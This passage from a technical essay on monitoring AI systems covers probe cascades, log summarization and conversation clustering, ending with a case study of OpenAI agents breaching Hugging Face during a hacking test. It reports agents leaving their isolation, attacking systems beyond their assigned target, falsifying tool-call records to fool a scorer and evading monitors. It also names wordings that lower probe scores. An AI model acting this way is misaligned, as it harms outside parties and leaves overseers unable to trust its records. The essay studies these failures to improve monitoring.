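| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Conversations that escalate over several turns | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The probe missed far fewer known jailbreaks than Flash, and the cascade can keep that advantage because Flash can't overrule alarms that score above the upper threshold. Flash was much better at conversations and stories, but it can correct the probe's mistakes only when the probe's score falls between the two thresholds. If the probe gives a story a very low score, Flash never reads it. The published results combine all kinds of attack into one error figure for the cascade, so they don't show how often this happened.

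### Conversations with high stakes

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations, such as those about medical treatment, in which a model's output could have serious consequences. They trained the probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B using synthetic examples, then tested them on six other datasets, including medical records and attempts to misuse a model. The probes needed about a millionth of the computation used by language models with similar accuracy.

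The probe was not accurate enough to act on alone. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model caught 55%. A cascade that escalated only at this strict threshold could therefore catch no more than 43%. The probe caught many more when McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on 20% to 40% of ordinary conversations. That rate is acceptable if a false alarm only triggers a second check, but the second check then has to read at least a fifth of ordinary conversations.

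The cascade sends the conversations about which the probe is least certain to a language model, then averages the two scores. Using a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 40% of the conversations gave about the same AUROC as using it on all of them. In general, the cascades matched the language models with a third to a half of the compute, but they didn't improve on the best result of the strongest language model, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

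McKenzie and colleagues define uncertainty in a way that would work badly for rare events. They rank conversations by the probe's score and send those nearest the median to the language model. Half of the conversations in their tests were high-stakes, so the median was close to the boundary between the two groups. In the million-session example, however, the median session is harmless. Escalating the 5.5% of sessions nearest the median would use 55,000 checks on ordinary traffic, while any harmful sessions near the top of the ranking would keep the probe's score. They also tried escalating the highest or lowest scores and found the median more reliable, but only in the same balanced tests. A monitor for rare attacks needs to escalate sessions that score near its threshold for raising an alarm.

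### Adding terms only for unclear prompts

A cascade can be built inside a single probe, without a second language model. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Linear Probes* with a probe they call a truncated polynomial classifier.

A linear probe weighs each number in an activation separately, so it can't represent a rule like the earlier one in which a request is harmful when exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1. Adding the product of the two bits solves this, because

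a + b − 2ab

is 1 when exactly one bit is 1, and 0 otherwise. The polynomial classifier starts with a linear probe and can add a term for pairs of numbers, then one for groups of three, and so on up to five.

For an activation with 3,584 numbers, a complete table of pairs would have about 12.8 million weights, and larger groups would need far more. Oldfield and colleagues therefore build each additional term from 64 learned directions **u**ᵣ,

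Σᵣ λᵣ (**z**·**u**ᵣ)ᵏ,

where **z** is the average activation over all the prompt's tokens, λᵣ is a learned weight and k is the size of the groups. Each term takes about as much computation as 64 linear probes. They train the terms one after another and leave the earlier ones unchanged, so the classifier still works when it stops early.

After each term, the classifier converts its running total into a probability that the prompt is harmful, and it stops if that probability is close enough to 0 or 1. Suppose the limits are 0.1 and 0.9. If the linear probe gives 0.03, the classifier accepts the prompt as harmless. If the probe gives 0.40, the classifier adds the term for pairs. If that raises the probability to 0.93, the classifier stops and flags the prompt.

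All the terms together take about as much computation as 1 + 4 × 64 = 257 linear probes. If 2% of prompts needed the second term and none went further, the average would be 1 + 0.02 × 64 = 2.3 linear probes. In tests on harmful prompts, the cascade often matched the full classifier with only slightly more computation than a linear probe. But for an activation of this length, even the full classifier needs fewer than a million multiplications per prompt, while a language model needs billions for each token, so stopping early saves very little money.

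The gain in accuracy was also small. On the test set, the full classifier raised the F1 score (out of 100) from 88.03 to 88.86 for Gemma-3-27B and from 85.53 to 85.57 for a Qwen3 model. The largest gain among the four models was 1.35 points, and extra terms sometimes made the results worse. The change of data had a much larger effect. Gemma's linear probe scored 97.83 on validation examples from the same collection as its training data, almost ten points higher than on the test set.

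All the terms use the same average activation, so when a long prompt dilutes a harmful sentence, the later terms contain little more information about it than the first one. And if the linear probe classifies the prompt as harmless with high confidence, the classifier never computes the later terms.

### When the screen is confident and wrong

The screen can use a low threshold because the requests it escalates get a further check rather than a refusal. But a low threshold helps only with attacks that score as at least slightly suspicious. If an attack scores lower than most harmless traffic, the cascade would have to escalate most of that traffic to catch it.

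This can happen when inputs differ from the screen's training data. The attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained only on short prompts missed 88% of long attacks but only about 10% of short ones. A cascade might recover some of the long attacks, because a score just below the alarm threshold can still fall in the uncertain range. A cascade would help very little in the earlier example of a plain average, where ten harmful tokens barely changed the score of a long prompt. Any threshold low enough to escalate that prompt would also escalate a great many harmless ones.

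The second check would often have caught these attacks, since Flash missed only 6% of those in long prompts. But the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55%, so a cascade that used it as the second check would miss many attacks in long prompts even with a perfect screen. The rolling-window probe did much better on long prompts, which shows that a better screen can fix a known weakness, though it is hard to find the weakness before attackers do.

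McKenzie and colleagues wrote roughly 100 difficult prompts by hand and found other ways to lower a probe's score. Humour sometimes lowered it, as did ethical language in an unethical request, such as one that advocated "responsible money laundering". A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a holiday itinerary. These examples can't show how common such failures are, but none requires technical skill. An attacker who finds wording that gets past the screen avoids the second check entirely. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

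There is also good evidence that probes and language models make different mistakes, so combining them can work better than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests. Their Haiku-based classifier's scores agreed less closely with their probe's scores than with those of another language-model classifier. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone or averaging the two language-model classifiers. They chose the best weights using the test data, but equal weights worked nearly as well. McKenzie and colleagues found that combining their probe with a small language model improved the results, even though the language model was worse than the probe on its own.

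But a cascade benefits from these differences only when both checks score the session. Suppose a system escalates an exchange when the probe's score is above −2, and refuses it when the weighted total is above 0. An attack that scores −1 on the probe and 2 on the classifier reaches

0.55 × (−1) + 0.45 × 2 = 0.35,

so the classifier corrects the probe's mistake and the system refuses. Another attack scores −3 on the probe and would score 5 on the classifier. Its total would be 0.60, an even clearer refusal, but the probe's score is too low for escalation and the classifier never runs.

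Running two different screens and escalating a session if either flags it could reduce the number of missed attacks. If each screen escalated 5.5% of the traffic, the second-stage check would have to read at most 11%. If each missed 5% of attacks and their errors were independent, only 0.25% of attacks would get past both. But their errors would probably overlap more than that, especially if both screens learned from the same examples.

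Another remedy is to give the screen an easier task. Manohararajah and Thangarasa describe how OpenAI checks for biological misuse of GPT-5's thinking models. A fast classifier identifies the topic, and a reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the response. A polite tone or a claim of good intentions shouldn't much affect a screen that only has to recognise biology. The drawback is that harmless biology questions also go to the second check. Such a screen can still fail if the attacker hides the topic, as when testers of Anthropic's earlier classifiers had the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings".

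Neither remedy helps a company notice an attack that still gets a low score. The second check's records contain only escalated sessions, so the company can find such attacks only by examining a sample of the sessions the screen didn't escalate.

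## Summaries of long logs and events spread over many records

A cascade scores each session separately, so it can miss harm that is apparent only when sessions are viewed together. Suppose a user asks an agent to open a web page and click on an advertisement. This might be a company testing its own website, but if the same user makes the request 5,000 times, it is probably fraud, in which someone collects money for advertisements that no customer saw. A reviewer who read only one of the records couldn't tell whether it was testing or fraud.

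A monitor has to choose which records to read together and shrink them enough to fit into one check, because there are too many combinations to check every one. A million records form about 500 billion pairs, and click fraud involves far more than two records.

### Two rounds of summaries

Anthropic faced this problem in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the method Anthropic added to its usual classifiers. Hierarchical summarization keeps a short description of each interaction, whereas a classifier keeps only a score, which leaves out most of what a later check would need to recognise a pattern.

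In the first round, a language model reads one prompt and Claude's response, which together can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The model then writes a summary of a few hundred tokens, covering what the user wanted, any effects in the real world, and details such as the language used.

In the second round, a model reads hundreds of these summaries at once, usually all from the same user, and writes a usage report. The report breaks down the user's activity by type, discusses possible harms and cites representative interactions. The model also assigns the activity to one of several tiers of harm, which its instructions define with examples, and the tier determines which reports go to human reviewers.

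A reviewer reads the report first. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions to check the report's account of them, and a random sample of others to help judge whether the cited ones are typical.

Suppose a user has 300 interactions of 50,000 tokens each, or 15 million tokens in total. If each interaction is summarized in 300 tokens, the second round covers only 90,000 tokens, which fit into a single check. A reviewer who then opened ten interactions would read a thirtieth of the original log.

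The summaries work as a text index. Each block of a log has a written description instead of a maximum message size, and citations lead back to the records. A description can reveal things nobody planned to search for, whereas a maximum size helps with only one kind of question. For example, Anthropic's monitor flagged attempts to buy ingredients and parts for explosives, although its list of harms didn't mention such attempts.

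Hierarchical summarization also saves work later than an ordinary relevance test does. A language model must first read every interaction in full to summarize it, so the first round takes about as much computation as checking everything with a model of that size. The method mainly saves reviewers' time and the computation needed to reread the log. In the example, each further question about the user requires reading 90,000 tokens instead of 15 million.

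### What the summaries lose

Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original interactions, which came from internal attack tests and real use. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding whether the interaction was harmful. These figures include summaries with minor deficiencies.

The ratings don't measure how often summaries include rare harmful events. If one interaction in 10,000 were harmful, a model could leave out the harmful part every time and still produce complete summaries of more than 99% of ordinary traffic. Raters who compare one interaction with its summary also can't know which details will matter in combination with other interactions. For example, a rater could reasonably call a summary complete without an advertisement's address, even though the same address appearing in 5,000 records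 would reveal the fraud.

Usage reports are harder to evaluate because they draw broader conclusions. Sumers and colleagues found the reports very reliable in practice and measured the precision and recall of the harm tiers against reviewers' judgments. But the reviewers had also started from the reports. If a report left out the harm, the tier and the reviewer's judgment would probably both be wrong, and the comparison would count this as agreement.

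A simple calculation shows how losses could add up. Suppose an event is spread over ten interactions, and each summary keeps the decisive detail with a probability of 0.98. This number comes from the completeness rating, which doesn't measure how often individual details survive, so the calculation is only an illustration. If the errors are independent and the monitor needs all ten details, the event survives the first round with a probability of

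0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

If any one detail is enough to detect the event, the monitor misses it only when all ten summaries fail, which has a probability of 0.02¹⁰, or practically zero.

The independence assumption matters a great deal here because the same model writes all ten summaries from the same instructions. If their omissions were perfectly correlated, the ten summaries would all keep the detail or all drop it.

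| Details the monitor needs | Survival if errors are independent | Survival if errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Any nine | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Any one | almost 1 | 0.98 |

Real summaries are probably somewhere in between, so repetition protects less than the independent calculation suggests. If the model never includes web addresses, 5,000 records of click fraud are no easier to detect than one. The second round can also lose the event. If it detected the pattern 90% of the time, an event that needed all ten details would have about a 0.74 probability of reaching the final report.

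In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the method outside Anthropic. They gave agents 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall, and had language models monitor them. Monitors that judged the agents step by step usually detected between 65% and 85% of the tasks. One task was to copy photos into an upload folder so that someone could steal them later. A monitor that read only the commands judged this harmless, since a backup would look the same. A monitor that also read the instructions and the agent's reasoning flagged it as harmful.

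Tian and colleagues found that summarizing the steps and then judging the summaries together improved detection by up to 13%, but they still considered monitoring unreliable. They tested one agent and two monitor models, both now old. Most runs ended within eight to ten steps, so the result supports reading steps together but doesn't show how well the method works on hundreds of interactions. The detection rates cover only malicious tasks, so they don't measure false alarms.

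### Clusters of conversations from many users

A report on one user can't show that 200 others are doing the same thing. Anthropic has another system, Clio, for finding such patterns (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model extracts attributes of each conversation, such as its topic. An embedding model turns the topic descriptions into vectors, and the standard k-means algorithm groups the vectors into a chosen number of clusters. A language model then reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and summary. Finally, Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $48.81, or a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

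In one large cluster, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. Clio groups texts by meaning, so it also caught campaigns whose wording varied too much for text matching to detect.

Clio can also reveal what a screen misses. Tamkin and colleagues had a language model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly matched, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of role-play on sensitive themes. This comparison can't reveal harm that both the classifiers and the rating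 model miss.

Clio is a poor tool for finding a single extreme case, as its developers acknowledge. Suppose one request for help with a nerve agent is clustered with 999 chemistry homework questions. If the model reads 50 of these conversations to write the cluster's title, it has a 95% chance of missing the request. Even if it reads the request, one unusual conversation in 50 may not change the title. Clio normally discards small clusters to protect users' privacy. Anthropic keeps them in safety investigations, but this doesn't help when the harmful request is in a large cluster.

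In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. This result and the ratings of the summaries show that the method describes typical traffic well, but they give little information about rare events.

The two systems therefore miss different events. Hierarchical summarization could describe the nerve agent request in its report on that user, but may miss a campaign in which each account does very little. Clio is more likely to find such a campaign.

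### Checking a question and its answer together

A monitor can lose context even within one conversation if it divides the text too finely. The best direct evidence comes from Cunningham and colleagues' tests of Anthropic's classifiers for weapons questions. The older system checked prompts with one classifier and answers with another, which wasn't given the prompt. A harmful exchange could get through if neither half looked harmful on its own. The single classifier that replaced them processes both together.

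In the attack tests described earlier, the new system had about half as many high-risk vulnerabilities per query as the older one (two in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000). Four of the older system's 13 vulnerabilities worked on all eight test questions, and testers took 27 hours on average to find them. Only one of the new system's vulnerabilities worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

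These results favour joint checking, but less strongly than the totals suggest. At the older system's rate, the testers would have found 4.2 vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries on average, and two or fewer about one time in five by chance. The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, because earlier work found that such a system's resistance to attacks depends mostly on its classifiers.

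The new system also used a larger model to check answers than the older one did, which is why it cost about 50% more to run. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the larger model rather than from including the prompt. Separating the two effects would require testing the same model on answers with and without their prompts.

### Searching stored agent logs

An agent's log can contain hundreds of messages, so a monitor has to decide how much to read at once. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (October 2025) presents a case study of searching such logs. Nine models each attempted 71 hacking exercises ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts, many of them more than 10,000 words long.

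The researchers read a sample of the transcripts and then searched for the problems they had noticed. Counting messages was enough to reveal one of the biggest problems. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. The model had barely attempted these exercises, so its results on them couldn't show whether it could solve them.

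For less obvious behaviour, the UK AI Security Institute used GPT-4.1 to check each message for a particular statement, such as a claim that the task was impossible with the information provided. Checking 90 transcripts cost about £30 per statement. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100 per statement. The actual cost would probably be lower, because the 90 were failed attempts that had used their whole token budget.

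The researchers first gave GPT-4.1 whole transcripts but found that checking one message at a time was more reliable. They then calculated the share of messages in each transcript that contained the statement. This method also summarizes the transcript in two rounds, but with a yes-or-no label for each message instead of a paragraph. Labels are easy to add up, but they can reveal patterns only in statements that someone chose beforehand.

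Some questions can't be answered by reading one message at a time. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) wanted to distinguish agents that refused a task from agents that refused at first and then did it, so their checking model had to read the whole transcript. In a test on 400 samples, it chose the right one of four categories 99% of the time. But refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so this result doesn't show that a model would notice a subtle theft in a long log.

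Dubois and colleagues recommend choosing how much text to check based on the question. A tool timeout is visible in one record, but spotting an inconsistency may require the whole conversation. They also advise dividing long transcripts into chunks, because models tend to overlook things in the middle of long texts. They consider it an open question how quickly a check becomes less reliable as transcripts get longer.

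Some transcripts are too long for any model to read at once. *SAFARI* presents a method in which a model searches the transcript with tools, reads selected segments and keeps notes between steps, so what it finds can guide what it reads next. But the method is designed to explain why an agent failed, so the search starts from a known failure. A monitor usually has to find out whether anything went wrong, and it may stop searching before it reaches the relevant segment.

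Agents also summarize their own logs when they run out of room. In *ACM* (2026), each summary has a number that the agent can use to retrieve the original messages. A monitor could use the same numbers, as reviewers follow the citations in a usage report. However, if a summary leaves out the suspicious detail, it gives the monitor no reason to open the originals.

An agent's own summaries are a poor substitute for the log because they are meant to help it continue working. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) examines summaries that drop side constraints, which are conditions attached to a task. One of the paper's summarizing prompts asks for the current state, the next steps and lessons learned. A summary might keep the instruction to send the payroll file to Bob but lose the condition that Ana must approve it first. If the agent then sent the file without Ana's approval, it would seem to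 be following its instructions to a monitor that read only the summary and what came after it. The monitor would need the original messages to detect the violation.

### How to group the records

A second-round summary can reveal a pattern only if the relevant records are in the same group. Grouping by user, as Anthropic usually does, fails when someone spreads the activity over many accounts.

Developers who train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation, can spread their requests over many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives a typical prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks ordinary, but Anthropic received variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, according to The Hacker News (2026). If such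 a network sent 100,000 requests a day, each account would send about five on average, and a report on any one account might contain nothing suspicious.

Resources that the accounts shared provided better evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports that Anthropic identified the companies behind the accounts partly through related IP addresses, the infrastructure the requests came from and other technical details of the requests.

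The table compares four ways to group records.

| Grouping | What it can reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| By user | One account clicking on thousands of advertisements | A campaign spread over many accounts |
| By task | Harmless-looking steps that add up to a theft | A plan divided into separate tasks |
| By shared resource | Many accounts using the same file, website or IP address | A plan that uses a different resource for each step |
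| By time | A sudden burst of similar requests | A slow attack, or a few harmful requests in heavy traffic |

Grouping by task works well for the 72-message password theft described earlier, because all the steps belong to one job. It works less well when attackers divide the job among several agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which dividing the job this way defeated Anthropic's monitoring.

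Grouping by resource has the same weakness as slicing a log by file name, because a resource with two names ends up in two groups. A popular resource can also produce a group too large to summarize usefully, since millions of harmless requests may involve the same search engine.

A monitor can combine several groupings with little extra reading, because it can reuse the first-round summaries. In the earlier example, reading a user's 300 summaries took 90,000 tokens, compared with 15 million for the original interactions. Each additional grouping of the same records would add about 0.6% to the amount of text the models read. But the monitor can group summaries by the advertisement's address only if it has kept the address. Having ordinary code copy account names, file names and web addresses into separate fields is safer than relying on a language model to mention them in its summaries.

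Even the right group may be too large for one check. If a user has 3,000 interactions and the model can read 300 summaries at once, the monitor has to divide the summaries into ten batches. A theft in ten steps could have one step in each batch. A third round of summaries could connect the steps, but only if every batch report included a step that looked harmless within its batch.

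## Choosing which workloads to monitor and the Hugging Face incident

Before a company uses any index, probe or summary, it has to decide which workloads to monitor. Grouping records well doesn't help with those that never reach a monitor. A workload is a kind of job the company runs its models on, such as answering customers, writing code for its own staff, or training and testing new models. Choosing workloads is a relevance test for whole categories of activity, and it usually rests on someone's judgement of where the risk is. Coverage is the share of activity that reaches a monitor, so a coverage figure means little unless we know which activity the total includes.

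### Coding agents at OpenAI

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. A strong language model, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the full conversation, including the agent's tool calls and its chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). The system sends more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Most of the unmonitored 0.1% came from custom or local setups.

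Over five months, the system monitored tens of millions of coding sessions, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations, or at most about one in 10,000, triggered moderate-severity alerts, which is few enough for people to review. Many of these alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the monitor. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare behaviour such as coherent scheming.

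OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging but a weak test of recall, because employees report only what they notice. The comparison wouldn't include a subtle problem that both the employee and the monitor missed.

The unmonitored traffic is a small share of the total, but it is not a random sample. If OpenAI ran ten million sessions and the 0.1% applied to sessions, about 10,000 would go unmonitored. People tend to build custom setups for unusual work, so problems could be more common in those sessions than in the monitored ones.

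### The attack in July 2026

A few months later, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test called ExploitGym. The test measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Many had unsolvable tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat.

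Two members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

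OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16 without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, while investigating a July 19 alert about its own systems.

### Why coverage needs a denominator

According to the report, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on internal coding workloads rather than research workloads, which include tests such as ExploitGym. The 99.9% figure is a percentage of coding traffic, so even if it is correct, it provides no information about the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

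A simple formula shows how much a gap of this kind can matter. If w_k is the share of all important events that occur in category k, c_k is the coverage of that category and r_k is the monitor's recall on what it reads, then

overall recall = Σ_k w_k c_k r_k.

Suppose half of the important events occur in coding and half in research, and the monitor catches 90% of those in the sessions it reads. With 99.9% coverage of coding and none of research, overall recall is

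0.5 × 0.999 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 × 0.9 ≈ 0.45.

Closing the remaining 0.1% gap in coding would add less than 0.05 percentage points, while covering half of the research workloads would add 22.5. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real shares, and OpenAI may not know them either, since it would have had to look for important events in the research workloads to find out.

Coverage also depends on the unit used to measure it. If there are 1,000 coding sessions of 50,000 tokens each and ten research runs of five million tokens each, monitoring only the coding sessions covers 99% of all sessions and runs but 50% of tokens. The token figure is more relevant if a longer run gives an agent more opportunities to do harm. In ExploitGym, OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they were allowed to reason for longer.

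OpenAI's two accounts of its earlier coverage differ slightly. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published shortly before the technical report, says that monitoring also focused on reinforcement learning runs for its most advanced models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and learns from the rewards. The difference matters because some of the behaviour behind the attack developed during such training. OpenAI later searched its stored records and found that agents in training had occasionally improvised ways to communicate. Serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, became much more common over one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

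If a monitor covered that run, either it missed the trend or nobody acted on what it found. If no monitor covered it, the problem was a lack of coverage. Neither document says which happened, but both report that monitoring did not cover every workload in which a model used tools.

### Unread activity, alerts without enough action, and disabled safeguards

OpenAI monitored the research workloads with a cybersecurity tool that watched the network but didn't read the agents' reasoning. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, the tool reported that something in the research environment was scanning for open network connections. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a piece of shared software as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

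A second alert followed on July 5, after heavy use by the agents had made the shared software unavailable. This time the responders found that someone had taken over the software with administrator rights. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. The cyber tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way to reach the internet. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board was significant.

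These alerts reached people, so more coverage alone would not have solved this part of the problem. The responders needed to recognise that agents meant to work alone were cooperating, and they needed a rule requiring them to stop the test. Stopping the one run on June 27 might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had not yet launched the agents that carried it out. Keeping the whole test offline until someone understood the message board would have been more likely to prevent it.

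Not monitoring the agents' chains of thought was a coverage failure. The agents often wrote that they were acting outside their task. Wijk and colleagues quote one agent noting that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's infrastructure. A language model reading that sentence could have recognised a problem that was much harder to infer from network traffic. OpenAI had stored the chains of thought but searched them only after the attack.

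OpenAI had also disabled the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The agents ran without the instructions that customers' agents receive and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run.

OpenAI says its usual classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, but this doesn't show that they would have singled out the attack. ExploitGym asks agents to hack a target, so a classifier that looks for hacking would also flag an agent that follows the rules. The auto-review result is more useful. When OpenAI ran this check on some of the records from the attack, the check flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and gives no false positive rate.

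To measure a model's full abilities, testers must switch off the systems that block it, but they can leave on a monitor that only raises alerts. Anthropic's shadow deployment, described earlier, scored traffic without refusing any of it. During a hacking test, such a monitor would need to check whether an agent had gone beyond its assigned target, because checking for hacking in general would flag almost every run.

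### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The dates make this plausible. Agents set up a message board at 16:01 UTC on July 8 and first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on July 11, about 60 hours later. A monitor could have missed the first 36 hours of this activity and still paged the team more than a day before the breach.

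But this is a company's judgement of its own system, made when it already knew what had happened. OpenAI says the review after the incident helped it recognise this kind of behaviour better. A monitor that detects a known attack may do worse on a new one, as the probes described earlier did on attacks unlike their training examples. OpenAI also doesn't say how many other alerts the monitor would have raised in the same period. According to Wijk and colleagues, the experiments that started on July 8 launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000 and the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, the real alert would have arrived with about 20 false ones.

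No independent party has checked the claim. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before they published their own, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and its planned changes.

Paging staff earlier would also have helped only if someone had acted on the page. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also working on infrastructure that would stop a test if nobody responds. Under the 30-minute rule, staff should have paused the run on June 27, because the alert was genuine. But they might still have classified the activity as normal for a hacking test, which is close to what they did at the time.

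### How the investigators chose what to read

Wijk and colleagues also had to be selective, even though they already knew that an attack had taken place. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web addresses. OpenAI later found 1,196 transcripts by searching for the location of the main message board together with "zz", the letters agents used to begin their messages. The two sets contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

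The investigators used the same two letters, "zz", to identify relevant entries on the message board. Its storage area contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with "zz". Most of these were fragments of about 6,000 files, and the rest included about 63,000 separate messages. The investigators and an OpenAI researcher also examined the other 18.8 million entries and concluded that they didn't look like deliberate communication, although most seemed related to cheating.

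The investigators then checked how much the transcript search had missed by picking 100 messages from the board at random and trying to find the action that had written each one. From this sample, they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity between July 7 and 13. The recorded actions accounted for only a bit over 90%, because parts of many transcripts were missing. Both the search and the check would have missed an agent that communicated only through other channels, though the investigators found signs that those channels carried only a small minority of the messages.

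Even after this selection, the investigators had far more text than they could read in the six days available. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average were three million, the collection would contain about 3.9 billion tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need nearly a hundred years of full-time work to read it. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, with about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, and inspected a small number of extracts themselves.

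This produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators say they often had to rely on without being able to verify. One of their AI agents left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that a code change submitted to Hugging Face under an innocent description was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious.

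GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any. They expect a human reader with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the accounts of why agents did things, since the investigators could compare the board's entries with the transcripts.

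### Whether the transcripts were accurate

The investigators also found that at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the collection, contained falsified tool calls, where the record differed from what the agent had run. The agents falsified the calls to deceive the automated scorer, on the mistaken assumption that it would check how they had reached their answers. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Their search had also missed some cases that they found in other ways.

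OpenAI's report, by contrast, says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the finding of falsified entries, unless the investigators' transcripts differed from those logs or OpenAI was describing other attempts. Neither report addresses the discrepancy.

It is safest for a monitor to assume that a transcript can be wrong about what an agent did, even when the agent can't edit the stored copy. Comparing the transcript with records from a separate system, such as the network, would make a false entry easier to detect. The agents' reasoning also helped in this incident, because they openly discussed their plans to deceive the scorer. Monitors may not be able to count on that with later models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra includes less incriminating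 information in its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is better at controlling what it writes there.

### Monitoring everything or choosing

OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload in which a model has access to tools. By August 2026, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol had access to tools. After finding on August 7 that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, it extended the requirement to all of Astra's work with tools. When it released Astra in September, it applied similar monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools.

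The main argument for monitoring every workload is that choosing among them requires a company to know in advance where the danger is. OpenAI had concentrated on the workloads it considered riskiest, but the attack came from a test it regarded as isolated. Research workloads can also be more dangerous than products, because they often involve unreleased models and lack the usual safeguards. When agents cooperate across workloads, a monitor can group their records only if it covers all of those workloads.

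OpenAI describes a cascade in which classifiers check the model's activations at every token it generates and escalate possible problems to automated investigators. This covers every session, but sessions with low scores get only the classifier check.

Monitors can also miss misbehavior in the workloads they cover, for the other reasons discussed earlier. When OpenAI asked Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks while avoiding detection, the model sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. These tests don't show how often it would hide unprompted, because OpenAI had told it to.

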